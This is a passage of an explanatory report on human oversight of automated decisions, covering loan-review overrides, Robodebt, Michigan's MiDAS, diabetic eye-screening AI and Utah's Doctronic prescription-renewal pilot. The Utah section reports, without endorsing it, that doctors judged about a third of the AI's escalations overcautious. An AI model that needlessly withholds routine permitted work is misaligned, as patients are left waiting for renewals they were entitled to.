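| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
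|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3,500 (70.0%) | 3,500 (70.0%) | 0 |
| Reviewers reverse 150 refusals | 3,630 (72.6%) | 3,520 (70.4%) | 2.2 points |
| Lender changes the cut-off instead | 3,575 (71.5%) | 3,575 (71.5%) | 0 |

The reviewers have brought back more than half of the old gap by changing only 1.5% of all decisions. Each reversal may look reasonable by itself, and many of the 130 people in group A may deserve their loans. But the reversals are unfair to similar people in group B whose refusals the reviewers left alone.

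The last row shows what the same reviewers could do without the power to override. They report that the model seems to overestimate the risk of applicants just above the 10% cut-off. The lender checks the loans it made by lottery and finds that applicants with an estimated risk between 10% and 10.5% default only about 9% of the time. It raises the cut-off to 10.5% and approves 150 more people a month, 75 from each group.

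A rule-level correction can also favour one group. If 140 of those 150 applicants came from group A, the new cut-off would open a gap of 2.6 points. But the lender can count the applicants from each group before it changes the rule, whereas it can see a pattern in overrides only after reviewers have made them.

The new cut-off does not help someone whose salary the payroll feed recorded wrongly. A sensible policy would let reviewers override a decision when a document proves a factual error, but have them report anything that depends on their judgement of risk as a possible change to the rule.

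### Withholding an uncertain prediction or flagging it

Some lenders may still want an officer to decide the uncertain cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* compares two ways to arrange this. The system can withhold an uncertain prediction, so that the officer decides without it, or show the prediction with a yellow warning flag. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

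where *p* is the estimated probability of default. Entropy is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the model is certain. This suits a model that refuses anyone more likely to default than to repay. A lender with a 10% cut-off would need another measure, because its closest calls have an entropy of only 0.47.

Withholding uncertain predictions puts some applicants through a different process from the rest. Under-represented applicants, whose predictions are more often uncertain, wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. The officer also loses any useful information in the prediction. Flagging uncertain predictions keeps everyone in the same process, but its effect depends on how the officer responds to the flag.

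| Model's uncertain prediction | Officer's decision | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Will default | Refuse | The officer had good reason to agree, or deferred to a prediction based on thin data |
| Will repay | Refuse | The officer knew something the model didn't, or acted on prejudice or a dislike of uncertainty |
| Will repay | Approve | The officer confirmed the prediction, or accepted it without thinking |
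| Will default | Approve | The officer supplied facts missing from the data, or favoured the applicant |

The paper treats the second row as the most troubling, because the model alone would have made the loan. It favors flagging over withholding for reasons based on UK law. It reports no experiment and leaves open whether flagging improves decisions.

The fourth row could help people with thin files most, but the paper casts doubt on whether it usually would, citing evidence that most "lender overrides" are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. That evidence comes from a study by Angelova and colleagues of bail judges, not lenders. It is a reason to be wary of overrides in general, but it is weak evidence about loan officers.

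US government-backed mortgage programmes use software to recommend whether to approve an application. The software doesn't use race or neighbourhood, and lenders don't always follow its recommendations. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared applicants with the same recommendation and similar credit scores, debts and other recorded risks. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than comparable White applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. A well-known study of the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

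Even the remaining gap probably overstates prejudice. Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each lender was with White applicants, and found that stricter lenders had larger racial gaps while the least strict had almost none. This would be expected if strict lenders applied tougher standards to factors missing from the data, such as savings, and minority applicants were weaker on those factors. The stricter lenders' loans also tended to perform better than their recorded risks predicted. These findings don't rule out prejudice in some decisions, and the study also found that minority borrowers got worse service from lenders. For example, their loans were less likely to close on time.

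### Showing reviewers that the model may be biased

Reviewers can also be warned about bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the US public to grant or deny parole. The researchers gave Black and White candidates matching criminal histories, so neither race nor sex predicted reoffending. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts. The recommendations were right half the time.

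For each participant, the paper measured the difference in accuracy between Black and White candidates, ignoring its direction. The average difference fell from 26.6 points to 11.1, which the paper presents as a gain in fairness. But participants made more decisions in each successive condition, and chance produces larger differences when there are fewer decisions. The last column below gives the average difference expected from people with no racial bias who are right 60% of the time, roughly the accuracy in all three conditions.

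| Condition | Decisions each | Difference by race | Difference by sex | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

Chance could therefore explain the whole fall. The difference by sex fell nearly as far, although the charts concerned only race. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but the figures are too close to chance to show that the charts reduced bias. A repeat with the same number of decisions in each condition could show whether they did.

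The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without help to 63% with the charts, while overall accuracy stayed the same. Participants rated the system with charts 65 out of 100 for ease of use, compared with 76 for deciding alone.

### How US lenders test their models

Lenders have more experience with checks that change the model than with charts for reviewers. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) about the programmes US lenders run to comply with anti-discrimination law. Lenders usually sort their models by risk and test the riskiest most thoroughly. Staff first look for proxies for race or another protected characteristic. Some keep lists of green, yellow and red variables, and ban the red ones. They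 then compare outcomes between groups, usually inferring race from surnames and addresses because they don't collect data on it.

If a model produces a large gap, many lenders look for a less discriminatory one that performs about as well. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. Several said this no longer works for complex models, which can often reconstruct a missing input from the others. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the original.

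These programmes have made testing routine. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team, which firms not covered by these laws often lack. But the study documents procedures and doesn't measure whether they narrowed gaps in lending. An executive can reject the fairer model and accept the legal risk. Some firms won't accept any loss of performance to make a model fairer, even though one interviewee pointed out that a firm may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it.

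The choice of standard can also make a gap between groups look acceptable. One lender compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considered the model low-risk if it didn't widen the historical differences. If earlier overcharging had caused some of those defaults, the model would pass even though its predictions reproduced the effects of that overcharging.

Interviewees said that regular examinations by government supervisors drove this work more than lawsuits did. One said that "no one does this stuff out of the good and kindness of their heart". The programmes are therefore vulnerable when supervisors' priorities change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, said in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. It has since removed liability for unjustified unequal outcomes from its main credit-discrimination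 regulation. The interviews took place before that rule, so they can't show how much testing lenders have kept. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the smaller mortgage gap largely to better compliance with fair-lending law, and caution that open discrimination could become more common if enforcement weakened.

#### How much accuracy to give up

An independent review of Upstart's lending model shows where such testing can stall. The law firm Relman Colfax led the review under an agreement with two advocacy groups. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports lower approval rates for Black applicants but no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race. The reviewers also found an alternative model that would have narrowed the gap and was probably good enough for Upstart's business. Upstart updated its model before they finished, so they never recommended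 that alternative. Upstart refused their proposed test of how much accuracy a fairer model could lose, though it adopted nearly all their other recommendations.

Suppose the current model scores 70 on an accuracy measure, give or take 1, and a fairer one scores 69.5. Relman Colfax would accept the fairer model because 69.5 is within the current model's margin of error. Upstart compares the two models directly. It might find a difference of 0.5, give or take 0.2, and would then reject the fairer model. Both calculations can be correct because they measure different things, and someone has to decide whether a small but real loss of accuracy is worth a narrower gap.

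The review also treated a gap as large enough to matter only if one group's approval rate was less than 90% of another's. That threshold would miss the difference in how often reviewers reversed refusals in the lender example. After the 150 reversals, group B's approval rate is still 97% of group A's. But reviewers reversed 8.7% of group A's refusals and 1.3% of group B's, so group B's reversal rate is 15% of group A's. A lender therefore needs to test its overrides separately from its final approvals.

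### When the filter is biased

Automatic checks need no reviewer, but people still choose what counts as normal. Suppose the lender's software treats an application as a probable data error if the applicant's monthly income varies too much. The lender bases the limit on the files of salaried applicants, whose incomes vary by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. It sets the limit three standard deviations above that average, at 19%. Couriers' incomes vary by 19% on average, so the check flags about half of them.

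If 9,600 salaried people and 400 couriers apply, the filter stops about 13 salaried applicants and 200 couriers. Couriers make up 4% of applicants and 94% of the cases stopped, although every income is genuine. (This assumes that the variation follows a bell curve in each group.)

The harm depends on what the lender does with the flagged applications. If it refuses them, couriers lose loans. If it drops them from the training data, the next model learns about couriers only from those with unusually steady incomes. If it leaves them out of the audit as bad data, reviewers never see the mistake. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem "QC-induced selection bias" in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a review of medical data. They also describe how bias might grow as data pass through labelling, synthetic data generation and quality control, but present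 this only as a hypothesis.

The lender can find the problem by counting who gets filtered out and auditing a random sample of those cases. It could then set a separate limit for people with irregular pay, which would catch a courier's misplaced decimal point without treating ordinary courier income as an error.

### Blinding, second reviewers and written criteria

Blinded review hides names, photographs and other direct signs of group membership from the reviewer, but it leaves proxies such as a school or employer. On the Danish recruiting site, which used blinding, women were still less likely than men to be selected, although differences in qualifications may explain some of the gap.

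Blinding the engineers who build a model can also stop them from fixing its bias. Many of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study keep race data away from their engineers, partly so that nobody puts race into a model. At some, engineers can't see the bias test results either. One interviewee described being told to change a model without knowing how. The lender in the example could blind the officers who judge individual files and give the group totals to a separate analyst. Neither the Danish study nor the interviews measured how blinding affects a reviewer's overrides.

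A second reviewer, like the panels in Arbuzov's model, reduces noise more than shared prejudice. Requiring both reviewers to agree before reversing a refusal could even widen the gap between groups. Suppose each reviewer, judging independently, would reverse 30% of refusals in group A and 15% in group B. Both would agree to reverse 9% in group A and about 2% in group B, so group A's two-to-one advantage would become four-to-one. This is a hypothetical calculation, and real pairs of reviewers may behave differently.

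Written criteria leave less room for prejudice only if they tell reviewers what to do when factors conflict. Earnest had a five-page list of factors but, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, no written policy on how to balance them. *Unequal Uncertainty* proposes that reviewers also record why they agreed or disagreed with each prediction. It calls this probably the best protection against rubber-stamping, but says researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. Recorded reasons can also be wrong. Earnest's staff chose reasons for refusals from a drop-down menu, and allegedly picked another reason when the real one wasn't listed.

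The lender can audit its reviewers in much the same way as its model. It could mix copies of one file into several reviewers' work, with a surname typical of group A on some copies and group B on others, and compare how often they reverse the refusal. The Earnest settlement requires yearly monitoring of any credit judgements staff make, controls on their overrides, and records kept for at least four years, but it contains no evidence of how well these measures work.

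The Upstart review put outside auditing into practice and changed how the company tests its models. But Relman Colfax could not make Upstart accept its standard for accuracy. Upstart also reported a new method for finding fairer models, but the review ended before anyone outside the company had checked it.

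## What has happened in systems that decided on their own?

Inquiries, trials and state records let us compare the checks on four systems with their results: Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS, an eye-screening system for people with diabetes, and a prescription service in Utah. Robodebt and MiDAS followed rules written by people rather than learned from past cases. They still matter for learned models because an agency has to find and stop a bad rule in much the same way as a bad model.

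### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to decide whether people had been overpaid welfare and how much they owed. It checked for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA.

The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two didn't match, the department asked the person to explain. When someone didn't answer, or couldn't find payslips from years before, the software recalculated the benefit using income averaging, which spreads the yearly income evenly over the fortnights.

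Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but not for someone who works half the year and claims benefits for the other half. Suppose a claimant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and honestly reports no income for the next 13. In a simplified version of the benefit rules, the full payment is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

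| Each fortnight | While working | While unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the claimant received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit the averaged income would allow | Not claimed | A$100 |

Every payment was correct, but the claimant seems to have received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights and gets a bill for A$5,200. Benefits exist largely for people whose income stops and starts, so the rule was least accurate for many of the people it applied to.

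Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask an employer for payslips. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week and leaving recipients to find the payslips themselves. The remaining checks were internal review and appeal to a tribunal, which worked only for people who objected. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who couldn't respond because of disability or distress. The department was supposed to exempt some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers that identified them often lapsed.

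*Accountability and justice*, which argued for a Royal Commission before one was set up, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, calculated that the scheme had cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Two mothers told the Commission that their sons had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

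The Commission heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Commission's report lets readers reconstruct what people in government knew.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Staff at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging doesn't fit the law, which assesses income by the fortnight |
| 2015 | Cabinet approves the scheme after reading that it needs no change in the law |
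| End of 2016 | The scheme faces heavy public criticism |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members rule that averaging alone can't prove a debt, and the department doesn't take these rulings to a higher court |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice finds the method unlawful, and the Department of Social Services never has it finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same conclusion |
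| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts solely from averaged income |

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects the finding. The Commission also records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

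A small audit could have exposed the problem within weeks. If one debt in five was wrong, a random sample of 30 checked against employers' payslips would have had about a 99.9% chance of including at least one wrong debt. But the department already had evidence of the problem, including the rulings, the legal advice and a warning from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who told the Commission that she had raised the wrong debts with senior staff in 2017. Another audit would have helped only if its result had obliged someone to suspend the scheme.

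Having an official approve each debt might not have helped either. An official who had to apply averaging would have produced the same bill for A$5,200, whereas one who had to obtain payslips first would have seen when the work stopped and found the mistake.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until August 2015, the system could decide by itself that someone had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. The person then had to repay the money plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a $1,000 overpayment became a $5,000 debt before interest. The state could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

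MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Someone who didn't reply within ten days could receive an automatic fraud finding. The questionnaire often went to an account on the agency's website that the person had stopped using when their benefits ended.

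According to claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS also spread income evenly over each quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, the software would assign them $500 a week for the whole quarter. An honest claim in week ten would look like a failure to report earnings. Fraud requires intent, so even a real mismatch doesn't prove it. A claimant can misread a form, or an employer can send the wrong dates.

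No official had to look at a finding before it took effect. Claimants could appeal, but only within a fixed period, and those who never saw the notice didn't know there was a finding to appeal.

Michigan later reviewed its fraud findings. It found no fraud in 93% of a first batch of 22,427 fully automated cases. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) gives the figures for the larger review that followed.

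| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, that is about 44,000 false findings. More than four in ten of the findings that involved staff were wrong, so involving a person did not guarantee a sound decision. Adding staff may not be the reason the error rate was half as high in those cases, because the agency may have sent them different cases from those it left to MiDAS. The percentages cover only people whom the agency accused, so they don't measure how often MiDAS was wrong about claimants in general, or how much real fraud it missed.

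If 85% of findings were wrong, an official who checked ten at random would have found eight or nine mistakes on average. The agency could have run this check before collecting any money. Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold compared with the old system. That was also a warning sign, but a manager who had bought software to catch more fraud might have taken it as proof that the software worked. The agency could distinguish better detection from mass false accusations only by reopening some of the files. A rule that staff must reach the claimant by phone whenever a questionnaire went unanswered would have removed the most obvious source of error.

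### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the vision loss, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, uses images of the eye to decide whether a patient should see an eye specialist. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2018 for use without a doctor interpreting the images.

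A staff member in an ordinary doctor's office photographs both of the patient's eyes. Software trained to recognise signs of damage then refers the patient to a specialist, advises another test in 12 months, or reports that the photographs aren't good enough.

Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, IDx-DR had to pass a test with fixed targets before it was used on the public. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures for the AI after four hours of training. Professional photographers separately took more detailed images, which an independent reading centre graded without knowing the AI's result. The targets were 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom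 the system refers) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears).

| Reading centre's verdict | AI referred | AI cleared |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 |
| Mild disease or none | 65 | 556 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The trial recruited extra people at higher risk, and after correcting for this, Abràmoff and colleagues report 87.2% and 90.7%. Both figures exceed the targets, but the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. The AI gave no result for 33 (3.9%) of the 852 people whom the reading centre could grade.

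Specialists also miss cases, so the 25 missed here have to be weighed against an imperfect alternative. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected between 33% and 73% of the disease that a similar reference standard identified. Many patients also never see a specialist.

Trials of the system in use have found the largest benefit on that last problem. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 either to an AI test during their diabetes appointment or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the other group. Of the patients whom the AI referred, 64% went on to see an eye doctor; the rest did not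 benefit from the referral, even if it was accurate.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller benefit in routine practice. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients tested rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the AI than at those that didn't. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the clinics with AI and fell slightly at the others. The clinics weren't chosen at random and the pandemic began between the two years, so other differences between the clinics may explain part of these results.

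One product's good result doesn't carry over to other products or to every clinic. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee et al., 2021) tested seven automated systems on images from 23,724 US veterans, and their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) followed a Google system in Thai clinics, where it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because nurses took them in badly lit rooms.

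Counting rejected images would reveal that problem quickly. If a clinic photographs 100 patients a week and the usual rejection rate is 3.9%, the upper limit on a control chart is 9.7%, so a rate of 21% would trigger an alert in the first week.

Missed disease is harder to detect, for the same reason that a lender can't see its wrong refusals. A clinic that heard back only from specialists would learn about the 65 people referred unnecessarily but not the 25 whom the AI wrongly cleared. To find those 25, someone has to check photographs of cleared patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe such an audit in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. They drew a random sample of about 1% of the patients screened with Google's system at 45 sites over more than four years, and ophthalmologists graded the images of 4,537 people. For severe disease, the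 system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. This sensitivity isn't comparable with the one in the 2018 trial, which included milder damage that is harder to recognise. But the audit is better evidence about daily use, because it covers ordinary patients and was large enough to include the few with severe disease.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a New York start-up, offers an AI service that decides whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Utah waived some of its licensing rules so the company could test the service. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) dates the launch to December 2025, while most other accounts date it to January 2026, when it became public.

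The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The original list has 192 medicines, including antidepressants, contraceptives and drugs for blood pressure and diabetes. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI may not start a new medicine or change a dose.

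A patient first proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds one with a different dose or schedule. It then asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If it judges the renewal appropriate under clinical guidelines, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy; otherwise it sends the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

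#### A release in stages

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Cases that doctors review | When they review them |
|---|---|---|
| One | All those of the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | All those of the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Accounts differ on whether these counts restart for each class of medicine. Fortune (2026) reports 250 reviews per medication category, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives 250 for each group of medicines. The signed agreement, which determines what the company must do, refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and mentions no separate count for any class. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also describes a review of the first 250 patients. The agreement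 doesn't require further reviews, though Doctronic may choose to do more and the state can require them.

The difference is large for the riskier medicines. The list has nine classes, so a separate count for each would mean 2,250 reviews before release. One class contains five blood thinners. If patients asked for every medicine equally often, only about 7 of the first 250 requests would be for one of those five. Alan Smith, the doctor who chairs the state's medical board, told the Associated Press that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer or another cause of internal bleeding (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

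The agreement also sets no minimum results that the AI must achieve before the next phase. Doctronic must measure, for example, how often doctors agree with the AI, but the agreement doesn't say how often they must agree. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it hasn't committed to act on any particular result.

#### What the first months showed

Utah had not tested full automation of prescription renewals by August 2026, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the programme was still in phase one. Doctors were approving every renewal, so the results to that point come from an AI with a human in the loop.

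In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overcautious, or about 9 in every 100 cases overall.

The state published two rates at which doctors agreed with the AI's recommendations to renew, 91% and 97%, both from the same reviews. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor accepted 91 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, on the other 9. A second doctor reviewed those 9 and accepted 6, so at least one doctor accepted 97.

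The 91% is the better measure of how often a doctor would have made the same decision as the AI. The 97% also includes decisions that the first doctor objected to but a second doctor approved, while no second doctor reviewed the 91 in every 100 that the first doctor approved. If second doctors had objected to 5 of those 91, both doctors would have approved only 86. But second doctors rejected about two thirds of the first doctors' objections, so some of the disagreement with the AI reflects variation among doctors. Fierce Healthcare also attributes the gap between the two rates to expected disagreement between reviewers.

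Doctors who agreed with the AI might still have missed something, because they judged each case on the information the AI had collected. These reviewers also worked for Doctronic. An August commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, noted that public materials don't show the system can see patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a patient doesn't know that a kidney test came back abnormal, neither the AI nor the reviewer would find out from the conversation.

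Doctronic has also advertised that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis in 81%.

On 22 October 2026, the public radio station KUER published less favourable figures, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is much lower than the 72% it recommended for renewal in the first five months. The two figures may measure different things, since some people could have given up or failed the identity check before the AI made a recommendation, but the published accounts don't explain the gap. For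 now, the lower figure is the better guide to how much work the system saves.

In the same data, both reviewing doctors disagreed with 13 renewals on safety grounds. If doctors had reviewed 600 renewals, those 13 would be just over 2%, roughly in line with the 3% from the earlier results.

No patient is known to have been harmed. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements it had analysed as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state had no robust evidence of benefit either, because it had planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

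#### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and objected that the state had not consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill and that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The department did not suspend the programme.

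The reply addresses the fear of immediate harm better than it addresses the lack of consultation. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists oversaw the programme, none of them doctors, and that the medical board learned of it from the news. Yet under the agreement, the board was supposed to receive the results of the performance tests. Someone with medical training has to define a serious error before any audit can count such errors. The AI office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

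The state also removed several medicines from the list over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, and arranged for ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's data. In October it announced outside evaluators and more AI pilots, including ones for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

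#### What 250 clean reviews would show

Suppose doctors had reviewed one renewal for each of 250 patients and found no serious errors. With 95% confidence, the true rate of serious errors would be below about 1.2%. That review would rule out a system as bad as MiDAS, but it could easily miss rare, dangerous errors.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance that 250 reviews find none | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals |
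|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 61% | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 10 |

If the next 1,000 were also clean, the bound would fall to about 0.24%. But for the drugs that prevent clots, 7 clean reviews would only put the error rate below 35%. Reviewing 250 patients for each class would lower every class's bound to 1.2% if all the reviews were clean. The agreement doesn't require that many reviews per class, but the lower bound is a good reason to prefer them.

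The reviews also apply only to the version of the system that doctors reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many escalations overcautious. A tuned system would approve cases that the old one escalated. These are probably harder than the ones it already approved, so the company would need new reviews for them.

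More reviews of the same kind wouldn't reveal errors caused by missing records, but a link to the patient's health record might. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require one in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It weighed the advantages of a link against the information that other US prescribers routinely have, which is a fair comparison because some doctors also renew prescriptions without seeing a full record. The state could also contact a random sample of patients three months after renewal and ask about side effects and hospital visits. Their answers would show what happened to people who took the medicine, which a doctor's agreement with the AI does not.

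### Faulty software or a faulty rule?

Robodebt's false debts came from failures of law and management. The department chose a method that didn't fit the law, and kept using it after its own advisers, tribunals and staff had objected. Clerks who divided a yearly income by 26 by hand would have sent out the same false debts.

Automation still made the mistakes worse. The department could not have sent 20,000 letters a week if each debt had needed an hour of a clerk's time, and clerks who had to ask employers for payslips would have kept finding that the averages were wrong. The department cut these enquiries along with the clerks, which saved money but also removed a way to catch its mistakes.

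In Michigan, the agency treated failure to reply as evidence of fraud, and clerks following that rule would have accused many of the same people. The 44% error rate in cases where staff took part also suggests this. But the automated process was also at fault, because it sent questions to accounts that people no longer used, and a clerk who got no answer could have tried phoning.

Both agencies had a financial reason to trust their systems. Australia had counted the expected debts as budget savings, and Michigan collected the penalties. No outside body could block either launch until the system met a stated error rate.

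The 25 missed cases in the eye trial are different because the software failed to recognise disease in a photograph, which no change in the law or management would have prevented. Such errors result from automating the judgement itself, and they can be weighed against doctors' errors and the harm to patients who never get examined. Utah's problems have both kinds of cause. The AI may misjudge a case, but people decided which records it could see, how many patients doctors would review and whether to set a pass mark.

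### Limits of the comparison

The four systems aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often automated systems go wrong. Robodebt and MiDAS are famous because they failed, and lawsuits and inquiries then forced the release of their records. A benefits system that worked well would not have led to a Royal Commission, and one that failed without attracting notice might never have had its findings reviewed.

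They don't prove that testing before launch made the difference either. The eye-screening system had a trial and did well, but it also answered a narrow question, had a reference standard that doctors accept, and made errors that the next yearly test may correct. The benefits systems had none of these advantages. Even with a careful trial of a fraud detector, an agency could find nobody able to say for certain which claimants had meant to deceive.

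Above all, the benefits cases lack a fair comparison with human decisions. Michigan's review doesn't give the error rate of fraud findings that staff made before October 2013, and Australian officials had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt. Without those earlier error rates, we can't tell how many of the false accusations staff would have made anyway.

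## What does the law require of fully automated decisions?

Some laws on automated decisions require a person to take part in each decision, some require people to control the system as a whole, and some let the affected person appeal. The last column shows whether an organisation could comply by having someone sign each decision without examining the case.

| Law | Must a person take part in each decision? | Must someone control the system? | Can the affected person appeal? | Is a nominal sign-off enough? |
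|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, starting with an impact assessment | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for some biometric identification | Yes | No, but they can ask for an explanation | No |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Only for some decisions that use sensitive data | Yes, starting with an impact assessment | Yes | No |
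| California's SB 947 | Yes, for discipline and dismissal | No | No | No, but a thin check might be |
| California's privacy rules | No | Yes, starting with a risk assessment | Often, or they can opt out | No |

### Europe's right to avoid a solely automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

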